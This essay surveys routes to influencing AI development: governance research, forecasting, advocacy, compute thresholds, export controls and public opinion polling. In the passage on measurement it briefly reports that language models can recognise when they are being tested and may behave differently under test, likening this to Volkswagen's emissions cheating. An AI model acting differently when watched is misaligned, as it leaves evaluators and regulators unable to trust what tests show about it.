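# Influencing AI development without doing technical research: governance research, forecasting, advocacy and how to compare them

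## The routes, and how each is supposed to reach a decision

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and their executives decide what to train and when to release it. But legislatures can forbid a release, investors can withhold money, and voters can make a subject too risky for politicians to ignore. So people who don't build AI systems or do technical research on them can still affect how the technology develops. They can research rules and institutions, forecast, campaign, work in government, or pay and train others to do these things.

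Most of this work is called AI governance. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, defines the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI, which includes both research and advocacy. Governance research is the study of the laws, norms, institutions and incentives that shape how people build and use AI, and of ways to change them. Advocacy is trying to get a decision-maker or the public to adopt a view or a measure. People in the field disagree about which of the two should get additional funding.

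The main routes, apart from technical research, are these:

| Route | What it produces | How that should reach a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Governance research | Analyses of existing rules and institutions, and designs for new ones | An official, legislator or company adopts a design, or calls its author for advice |
| Social research | Surveys and studies of what people believe about AI and how it affects society | Politicians learn what voters will support; campaigners learn which arguments work |
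| AI forecasting | Checkable estimates of which systems will exist, when, and with what effects | Someone acts earlier, later or differently because of the estimate |
| Advocacy | Arguments, coalitions, proposed amendments, public pressure | A decision-maker comes round, or fears the cost of refusing |
| Government posts | Advice, draft text, sometimes the decision itself | The office-holder decides, or sits beside the person who does |
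| Pressure on or inside companies | Changes in a company's policies and working habits | Executives change what they train, test or release |
| Funding | Time and equipment for people on the other routes | Through those people's work |
| Field building | Trained people who know one another | Through the jobs they hold later, perhaps years later |

One piece of work often uses several of these routes. An exit poll is social research, but Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) used one for advocacy in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They urged the next Senate leader to work on AI in public, citing the poll's finding that more than half of voters in the November midterm elections called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. (This is weak evidence about AI safety in particular, since many people dislike data centres because of water and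 electricity bills.) Detailed comment on a draft law is partly research and partly advocacy. In a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that carries congressional press releases, Representative Lori Trahan credited critics of an early draft with strengthening her AI safety bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, had been among those with concerns, and in a second Capitol Releases item praised the new version's auditing provisions and its narrower override of state laws. Both had reasons to be polite about the process, but the changes Purser listed are specific.

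Some governance research clarifies the problem, including how fast AI will advance, who will build it and which rules already apply. Some maps the options by identifying the actors who matter, the means each has to shape AI, and the ways others might influence them. The rest drafts and defends particular policies. *Advanced AI Governance* found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. Its author guessed that the review had caught at most 70% of the relevant work, partly because much of the important work is never made public. A newcomer who searches only published sources is therefore likely to duplicate some existing work.

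Some technical work belongs here too. A law requiring companies to pass a safety audit before releasing a model is only as good as the tests auditors can run, and somebody has to build those tests. Somebody also has to develop verification methods, which one country or company could use to check that another is keeping an agreement. An engineer who wants to affect governance may do more by improving these methods than by learning to write policy papers.

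### Assets first, decisions later

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which a piece of work should alter an outcome. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) set out a simple one in which research creates assets that later help someone make an important decision well. That person might be an AI researcher, an activist, a chief executive, a general or a head of state. An asset can be a technical solution or a strategic insight, but it can also be a shared perception of some risk, a competent adviser, or that adviser's credibility and connections.

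The model is useful because of the gap between its stages. Years may pass, so the asset has to last and be available to whoever ends up deciding. An excellent paper does not affect a decision if nobody making it has read the paper or knows its author.

In what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable for its written answers to specific, important questions. COVID-19 vaccine research roughly fits this model, since funders paid for it to get a usable vaccine. Dafoe suspects the model persists partly because researchers have to tell grant-makers a concrete story about what their work will produce. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from by-products of the research. Doing it makes researchers more competent, draws in experts from other disciplines, gives standing to people with thoughtful views, and trains junior researchers who then take jobs elsewhere.

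Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from something other than the written product. For technical safety research, he guessed a smaller share, though still more than half. He showed no calculation for either estimate, and at the time he led a research centre that trained people, so he had reason to rate training highly.

By-products are also hard to check, so anyone can defend a report that no official read by saying that writing it trained the author. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, complained that the community did too much unfocused exploration, named both AI Impacts and Dafoe's centre as examples, and thought researchers would often do better to focus on a theory of change. Dafoe disagreed less than it may seem, because he also thought that researchers usually get the by-products by aiming for good products, much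 as governments award science grants on the merit of the research while justifying the spending by the skills and networks it produces.

He qualified the 80% in a way that matters more now than it did in 2020. He wrote that the product model fits better as a problem becomes clearer, more urgent and more in need of a written solution, the extreme case being drafting a constitution for a new institution. The US Congress now has draft statutes before it, and a few pages on a single clause can be very valuable. For example, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares two drafts of Trahan's bill. The earlier draft gave most of the duties to the director of CAISI, the government's existing centre for AI standards and testing. The later draft gives them to a new under secretary and never mentions CAISI. The written product must account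 for well over a fifth of the value of work like this, though nobody has measured the share.

Dafoe's main historical case is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that such weapons would need global control to prevent an arms race. But nobody in 1913 could have written the plan, because events depended on Soviet and American bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage, technical details of how to make and control the material, the rules of the new United Nations, and the temperaments of a few men. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, relied on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost caused it to fail. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who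 presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted the proposal and argued for it poorly. Groves had also encouraged American decision-makers to believe that their nuclear monopoly would last a long time. He was wrong, but few people could correct him because he controlled the information about world nuclear supplies.

Dafoe concludes from this that a blueprint for controlling AI, written many years ahead, is almost certain to fail. He thinks the useful preparation is to have experts on a wide range of subjects who can adapt what they know and whom people in power already trust. The case is good evidence against early blueprints but weaker evidence for trusted experts, because Bush and Oppenheimer were trusted experts and the effort still failed. Knowledge of the period can still be useful, though. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety like the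 Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), so knowing how that committee worked is now an asset in Dafoe's sense.

### Three pictures of AI

The choice of route also depends on what one expects AI to be like, and here Dafoe distinguished three pictures.

In the superintelligence picture, one or a few AI systems become far more capable than people, perhaps after rapidly improving themselves. If that is coming soon, the groups most likely to build such a system matter more than anyone else, and effort should go into their culture, organisation and safety expertise. This favours technical safety work and putting pressure on companies from outside or within. Governance researchers would still have questions to answer, such as how to stop rivals from cutting corners in a race, and who should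 control the winner's system and share in its benefits.

In the ecology picture, many AI systems come to exceed human abilities in strategically important tasks, and no single system dominates. Some are like agents, and others are more like services or corporations. Eric Drexler's version has many narrow superhuman services. In Robin Hanson's, machine minds displace people economically without a single moment of takeover.

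In the third picture, AI is a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, and much of the danger is no one's fault. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, though no one person or group could have prevented these by behaving better. AI could likewise unsettle nuclear deterrence through better undersea sensors, or shift income away from workers, even if everyone involved acts sensibly from their own point of view.

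If AI is an ecology or a general purpose technology, the risk is spread across many scenarios and existing institutions will do much to determine the outcome. That makes research in ordinary policy fields, government posts and broad field building more valuable, and influence at a single AI company somewhat less valuable. Dafoe thought the different pictures of AI were compatible and recommended a mixed portfolio. He admitted that this makes priorities harder to set, because someone who gives weight to every subject has many more to choose among.

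Since 2020, people who expect superintelligence within a few years have gained a reason to work on legislation as well as on influencing the companies. Such legislation hardly existed when Dafoe wrote. In a November letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asked the Senate's Democratic leaders to consider banning "Recursive Self-Improvement", which means AI improving itself with little or no human direction. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one pending bill would let a federal agency limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

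### Four terms for comparing effort

Clearing chairs from a hall after a school concert illustrates the terms needed to compare routes. One helper can put away 40 chairs in an hour. A second adds only 30, because the two get in each other's way at the storeroom door, and a third adds 15.

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of effort, given what others already do. The third helper's marginal value is 15 chairs an hour. The fall from 40 to 30 to 15 is an example of diminishing returns, which means that each extra unit of effort tends to add less than the one before. The three helpers average 28 chairs each, nearly twice what the third one adds. Similarly, a successful organisation may have achieved much more per employee than one more employee would add.

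The counterfactual is what would have happened without the effort. If the caretaker would have cleared the hall at seven the next morning, the helpers' only effect was that the hall was empty overnight.

Leverage is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome. Suppose a parent spends ten minutes finding the key to a second door, which lets all three helpers work at full speed and move 120 chairs an hour instead of 85. Those ten minutes add 35 chairs in the next hour, whereas ten more minutes of carrying by the third helper would have added two or three. This comparison works only because it specifies the unit of effort (ten minutes of one person's time) and the outcome (chairs put away). A claim that some government post has "high leverage" is meaningless until someone specifies both.

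### Naming the decision

This arithmetic requires knowing which decision the work is meant to influence. The first task on any route is therefore to identify that decision, who will make it, when, and what would change that person's mind.

Stein-Perlman recommends a similar exercise, which begins with the actors one might affect and asks what they could do, what it would be good for them to do, and what their incentives are. Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster who commented on a draft of the piece, advised narrowing the focus to one particular person, because the researcher can then ask that person whether the work was informative and improve it. Stein-Perlman agreed but cautioned that people often misjudge what they most need to know and may act badly even when well informed, so their answers are good feedback but a poor way to choose the topic.

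One open question in December 2026 is whether Congress will create a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Three pending bills would put one in the Commerce Department. Under the July version of Representative Trahan's bill, a new under secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors (Office of Representative Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

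No single person decides what Congress does. It has 535 members, and a bill becomes law only if several of them in turn let it through. Committee approval is just one step. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes. Bills left over from the old Congress lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

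Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for AI regulation provides a usable version of the question. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published the framework in October without legislative text. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards and is not a regulator, would write safety standards for frontier models, but who would enforce them is still undecided. A committee aide told Roll Call, in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), that the enforcement mechanism would emerge as the framework became a bill, and that it might include civil or criminal penalties. The decision is therefore whether Cantwell's bill gives a federal body power to enforce the standards, and which body. The decision-makers are Cantwell and the aides who draft for her. She has announced no date, but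 a text could appear at any time from January, and wording is easiest to change before it circulates, so work intended for her should ideally be finished by the start of the session.

The last blank takes the most thought. Another paper in favour of independent audits would be unlikely to influence Cantwell, because the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) already proposes that models pass an audit before release. A comparison of the enforcement powers that other safety regulators hold, with draft wording attached, has a better chance, as does evidence about votes. Hickenlooper's letter puts the Democrats at 56 seats at most, and ending debate on an ordinary Senate bill takes 60 votes, so Cantwell needs at least four Republicans. Ted Cruz, the outgoing chair, has said that a federal standard must deal with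 the patchwork of state laws. Todd Young worked with Cantwell earlier this year on a bill for voluntary testing standards. Learning that Young would accept compulsory standards might influence Cantwell more than any argument on the merits. This is a guess about her reasons, and an hour with a committee aide would test it.

A second version concerns Chuck Schumer, whom Democratic senators chose as the next majority leader on 1 December (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader*, 2026). The decision in this case is whether a bill gets time on the Senate floor. Polling and pressure from other senators are more useful for influencing that than draft clauses, which are of little use. Hickenlooper's letter is a good example of such pressure. Its one request, sent to both candidates twelve days before the vote, was for a plan for AI regulation ready on the first day. The challenger,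 Chris Van Hollen, had published a plan by 23 November (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026), but he lost the vote. He might also have published one without the letter, since he was campaigning for the post.

Filling in the blanks does not guarantee a result. In June 2023 Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer in good time to object to his off-the-record meetings on AI, and by their own account he still did much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors. The blanks can also be filled in with the wrong person. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who leaves Congress in January, told his followers that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies pay for campaigns, and that only a president and cabinet secretaries can break the pattern. If he is right, work aimed at Cantwell and Schumer targets the wrong branch of government.

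## Doing governance research that someone can use

Once a researcher has named the decision and the person who will make it, the work has three stages: clarifying the problem, identifying the options and proposing a policy. *Advanced AI Governance* uses these stages to sort the literature. Real projects go back and forth between them, but the order is a sensible default because a well-drafted proposal is useless if it rests on a misunderstanding of the problem or goes to someone who can't adopt it.

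### The three stages and how they fail

Clarifying the problem means estimating the facts that the choice of policy depends on. A finished product at this stage answers one factual question in a form that an official could paste into a memo. A good example is "How many companies will train a model above this size by 2028?" The answer should give a number, a range, and a sentence about what would make the estimate wrong. A common problem is that no identifiable person needs the answer. One quick test before starting is to write down what the reader would do differently if the number were twice as high.

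People can respond to a new technology too late or too early. In the mid-2000s, campaigners failed to get "killer robots" onto the humanitarian disarmament agenda because the subject seemed too speculative. Lawyers gave early attention to weather modification and deep seabed mining, which took much longer to develop than they expected. *Advanced AI Governance*, which collects these cases, also cites a study of nearly 100 environmental issues on which people had invoked the precautionary principle. It found that false alarms were rare, but fear of them often delayed action. This is some reason to prefer being early, though new technologies may differ from environmental hazards.

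The second stage uses the terms key actors, levers (the tools an actor can use) and pathways (the ways other people can influence that use). The US Commerce Department is a key actor, an export licence is one of its levers, and a formal comment on a new rule is a pathway open to anyone. The result is a page or two on a single decision. It cites the legal power, names the official who exercises it, and explains what has to happen first and who can object.

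Work at this stage tends to fail by becoming a list of bodies. The literature review names dozens, down to the Global Road Traffic Forum, and warns that their importance differs hugely. That is fine in a literature review, but an analyst with a deadline needs to know which three or four bodies could act in time. Work can also fail by assigning a job to a body that lacks the power to do it, or by leaving enforcement unassigned, as Senator Cantwell's framework still does.

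For the third stage, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives five questions that work as a checklist for almost any rule on AI models. Which risks should the rule counter? Which models could pose them? What can be measured about those models? At what value should the rule begin to apply? What must the developer then do? A finished proposal answers all five in draft legal text and says who checks compliance and what happens to a company that doesn't comply. A paper that stops at the second question and recommends "stronger oversight of high-risk models" leaves a committee aide with the harder work of choosing the measure, the threshold and the developer's duties.

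Even good draft text can be unenforceable. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the technical tools available at the time, and found several duties that nobody knew how to carry out or check. For instance, the EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, but many risks had no existing evaluation. There was also no way to verify whether a company was training a large model, so a duty to report training runs depended on the company's honesty.

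### Why governments can count computing power

Computing power, or compute, is a good case study because papers, laws and export rules cover it, and we can compare their dates.

Regulators would like to know which models might be dangerous before anybody releases them. Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern. (Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and they disagreed among themselves about which of the policies they described would be desirable.)

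Data and algorithms are easy to copy, which makes access to them hard to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Chips are physical objects, and capacity that one person is using isn't available to anyone else. Their owner can also disconnect an unwelcome user. Training an advanced model takes so many chips that they are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and one estimate found only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023.

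Counting works because every chip has a known speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's older A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At full speed, about 53,000 A100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in a week.

The supply chain is concentrated too. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It used lithography machines that took decades to develop and that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government with influence over one of these companies can therefore affect the supply of advanced chips almost everywhere.

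Governments can track computing power to see who is training large models, steer it towards uses they favour, and restrict it to enforce rules. Some methods are ready, such as requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs, while others, such as chips that the authorities could restrict remotely, need more research. Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not what its chips are doing. Learning that requires reports from the owner, which raises privacy problems because most data centres also run work unrelated to AI.

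### Estimating the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data. The usual approximation is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the words and pieces of words that the model processes). The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

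A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 405 billion parameters and the same data, the total is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. These are roughly the sizes of two models that Meta released in 2024. With 15 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

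The formula is approximate, which matters for models near a threshold. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should count only the parameters in use. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, well under the EU line. The formula also leaves out any training after the main run.

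### From papers to rules

Thresholds on training compute determine which developers owe the government information or tests. Export controls determine who may have the chips. The main rules so far are these:

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls, October 2022, revised October 2023 | Performance of a chip | Set by chip specification | Barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations |
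| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (in force until January 2025) | Training operations | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, describe security measures, share safety test results |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Training operations | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
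| California's SB 53, 2025 | Training operations | 10²⁶ | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, with more duties for the largest companies |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Combined performance of chips serving certain foreign companies | 12,000,000 units | Get an export licence |

The American threshold is ten times the EU's. The 405-billion-parameter model above is well over the EU's threshold but only about a third of the way to the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would increase tenfold in about 20 months.

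The newest rule, from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), deals with a gap in the earlier controls: Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could still rent them in another country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Later changes of use also count, so an operator can't avoid the rule by buying chips for one customer and then renting them to a Chinese AI developer. Data centres that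 were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It also rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An A100 doing 16-bit calculations scores 312 × 16, or 4,992, so the threshold is about 2,400 A100s, or a smaller number of newer chips. At full speed, 2,400 A100s would need about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations and over four years to perform 10²⁶. Real training runs are slower because chips are idle some of the time while data reaches them.

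The 12 million threshold could still change. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. An outside researcher could calculate what a Chinese developer could train or run while staying just under the threshold, including by renting from several unconnected data centres, and propose a different number or definition. This work would have an identifiable reader, a deadline and a specific piece of text to change.

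### Which links are on record

This history may be a success for the researchers, and some of the links between their work and policy are documented. In 2018, Tim Hwang was among the first to write about why compute matters for AI governance. After the October 2022 controls, several papers pointed out that foreign customers could still rent chips, and proposed that cloud companies check who their customers are. The executive order of October 2023 then included such a check for foreign customers with very large training runs. Sastry and colleagues report this sequence, though two of them, Lennart Heim and Janet Egan, had written some of the earlier papers.

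Researchers also moved into government. Ben Buchanan, who in 2020 described AI's technical inputs as a triad of data, algorithms and compute, later became the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. Saif Khan, co-author of a 2020 paper on AI chips, later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Their careers fit Dafoe's view that much of the value of research lies in the people it trains. But we can't tell from their job titles what they argued for in office, or what the government would have done without them.

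The two papers discussed most here came out in February and May 2024, after the executive order and after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. They explain and defend thresholds that already existed, so they can only have influenced what came later.

Differing motives are another difficulty. Sastry and colleagues hope that controlling compute will help make AI safe and beneficial, while the US export controls were meant to slow China's technological progress, especially in military technology. So officials could well have adopted the controls without reading any AI safety research.

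The official explanation for the latest rule, on remote access, doesn't mention research. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Something other than research may also have influenced the 2023 order. *Advanced AI Governance* lists a *Mission: Impossible* film among the things that deepened President Biden's concerns about AI before he signed it.

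The rest is inference, but the dates best fit an account in which researchers helped to supply the designs and events determined when officials used them. Researchers had described the rental gap by 2023, about three years before this rule. A scandal can explain why a rule appeared in November 2026, but not why it included a formula for adding up linked data centres. Somebody must have worked out that formula, though it may have been government staff who never read the papers.

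### Objections to compute thresholds

Training compute is useful for setting a threshold only as a stand-in for danger. More compute tends to lower a model's error on its training task, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. These correlations are all loose. In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

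Heim and Koessler concede much of the first point, calling compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reply that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models worth examining. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which precautions the developer must take. EU law on online platforms similarly places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

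This is a good defence of duties such as notifying a regulator, which burden a developer little if the model turns out to be harmless. Banning a model on compute alone would need a stronger defence, and Heim and Koessler don't argue for that. They want crude measures to trigger light, reversible requirements. The filter also misses dangerous models below the threshold. The executive order's lower threshold for biological models partly addressed this, but only for a danger that somebody had anticipated. The AI Act is more flexible because the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk.

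Obsolescence is harder to deal with. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold over time. But compute also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a final training run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions, and found that performance per dollar was doubling roughly every two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more small developers over time, which is a reason to raise it. Whether to raise or lower it depends partly on how dangerous models of that size turn out to be, which a legislature can't know when it writes the law. The US had a similar problem during the Cold War, when it struggled to update its export controls on fast computers as quickly as the hardware improved.

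Their reply looks weakest on training done after the main run. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to leave it out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Yet they cited estimates that improvements made after the main run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results after its main run. The AI Act's preamble and California's law both include later training in the count, which is more burdensome but now looks like the better choice.

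Export controls face different objections, because their purpose is to withhold the compute itself. Critics say that they damage American companies and push China to build its own chip industry, and in 2023 Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made chip in its phones. Others reply that China was working towards independence long before the October 2022 controls. Both may be right, so the important question is how much the controls sped China up, which Sastry and colleagues don't estimate. China also retaliated by restricting exports of raw materials for chipmaking.

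Some proposals would go further and require a licence to use large amounts of compute. Critics fear that this would protect the biggest companies from competition. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and reviewing the controls periodically. These measures would protect students and small businesses but do less for a new company trying to catch up with OpenAI.

### Do better measurements lead to regulation?

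An argument circulated among technical researchers in 2026 that regulation often advances because somebody builds a tool that measures a harm or makes good conduct cheaper. The argument was based on cases in other fields, and its conclusion was that people with technical skills who care about governance should build such tools rather than move into politics or do safety work inside AI companies.

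Methane is the leading example. Oil and gas operations leaked huge amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Observers could then trace leaks to particular operators, and companies began repairing major leaks within days of detection. On this account, the imaging also led the EU to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Similarly, the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, gave regulators the repeatable measurements they needed for fuel-efficiency standards.

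Compute thresholds are decent evidence that policymakers favor what they can measure. Tests of a model's capabilities would be a better guide to its risk, but policymakers in Brussels and Washington chose a number that a developer can calculate before training. The thresholds also illustrate the danger that governments will regulate what they can count and neglect more serious harms that are harder to measure.

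The findings of Reuel and colleagues count against the stronger claim that tools drive regulation. The EU required evaluations for which no standard methods existed, and the US required reports of training runs that nobody could verify. Governments evidently pass rules before the tools are ready but can't enforce them well, so the safer conclusion is that measurement makes regulation work. The methane case can be read the same way. The EU had committed itself to cutting greenhouse gases long before satellites could attribute a leak to an operator, and the images helped it act on that commitment. The argument's examples are also nearly all successes. To know how often measurement leads to regulation, one would have to include the harms that people measured well but governments ignored.

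Methane is unusually easy to measure, too. Scientists agree on what it is and what it does to the climate, and satellites can detect it without the operator's permission. There is no comparable measure of an AI model's deception or its tendency to flatter users, and outside testers usually need the developer's cooperation. The model may also behave differently under test. *Advanced AI Governance* cites cases in which a language model could recognise whether it was being tested or used for real. Car regulators faced the same problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in ordinary use, which developers can do but outsiders mostly can't.

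The part about cost applies less well to AI. Solar panels displaced coal because they produce the same electricity for less money. A safety evaluation doesn't replace anything that an AI company sells, so making it cheaper removes an excuse for skipping it but gives the company little reason to do it. Cheaper evaluations would still help. METR, a group that tests AI models, has often spent several person-months on a single set of evaluations, and a regulator could hardly demand that for every new model. Tools that let auditors examine a model but not copy it would also answer some of the companies' objections about trade secrets.

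Pasteurisation is probably the closest parallel. Subsidised milk depots first showed that people would buy safe milk, and commercial investment then brought the cost down. But reducing typhoid outbreaks significantly also required mandatory standards. Engineers who build cheap AI evaluations will likewise need someone to get a mandate through a legislature.

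## Studying what the public and officials believe about AI

Legislators are more likely to pass such a mandate if voters want it and will notice whether they get it. Pollsters measure these two things with different questions. Prompted concern is what people express when asked directly about AI. Salience is how readily they think of AI unprompted, which pollsters usually measure by asking people to name the country's most important problem.

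### Concern and salience

Many Americans express concern about AI when asked about it, but few bring it up unprompted. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, which offers no list of answers, 1% of Americans had named "advancement of computers/technology" by October, compared with 26% for the government and 17% for the cost of living. The choice of pollster doesn't explain the gap, because when Gallup asked about AI directly, in *Americans Cool Toward AI*, more people than in past years said that it does more harm than good.

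The 1% is a rough figure because Gallup has no separate category for AI, and someone who expects to lose a job to AI may answer "unemployment". Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) avoided that problem by giving 1,500 likely voters in contested districts a fixed list of issues in May. Again, 1% chose AI as the top priority for Congress. But housing also got 1%, and voters surely care what their housing costs. A question about the single most important issue can't distinguish an issue that everyone ranks fifth from one that nobody cares about.

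Rating questions pick up those lower concerns, but they produce much higher percentages for every issue. Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in a Pew Research Center survey called the economy very important to their vote. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), where voters had to choose one issue, about 40% chose the economy. So a figure for AI means little without the figure for another issue from the same question.

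This also explains the exit poll that Hickok and Rotenberg cited, since AI can be a major factor for most voters even if almost none of them rank it as their top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), which probably reports the same poll, notes that data centres were not the most crucial issue. The concern people express when asked about AI is good evidence of which side they are on, but a researcher who wants to argue that voters will reward or punish a politician over AI needs evidence of salience, and preferably of votes.

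### Who answers, and what pollsters ask them

Labow's figures come from a probability panel, whose organisers invite people at random. The pollster interviewed 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used a cheaper method, opt-in web panels of people who volunteer to take surveys. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and reported a margin of error of 4.2 points.

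For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most 0.98/√n, or 3.1 percentage points for 1,007 people. The institute's margin is larger because it weighted the answers to match the electorate, so some people's answers counted for more than others'. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have had the same margin.

The formula covers only random sampling error, and the volunteers weren't randomly selected. The institute weighted for gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but that doesn't correct the results if people who take online surveys feel differently about AI from people who don't take them but match on all five traits. In 2023 the institute checked its method by paying YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and got similar results. But YouGov also relies on online volunteers, so the check could have missed a bias that both panels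 share.

The survey is most useful for showing how question wording affects answers, because the institute asked about similar policies in several ways. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, when the question was about testing top models for national-security risks, to 78%, when people had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to ban local data centres. Only 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative included safety rules and retraining for workers.

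The contrast is sharper for advanced AI. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Yet only 21% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when mandatory standards were also an option. These are different policies, so the answers don't contradict each other. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when the question mentions no drawbacks or alternatives. The finding that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" has this weakness, since the question didn't say how the switch would work or what it would cost.

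A sponsor's interests can affect which results get attention even when the survey is honest. The institute published its full questions and results, which many sponsors don't do. But its chart titled "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%" leaves out government-led safety standards, which 61% of Republicans supported, and coordination with allies, which 49% supported. Both figures appear elsewhere in the document.

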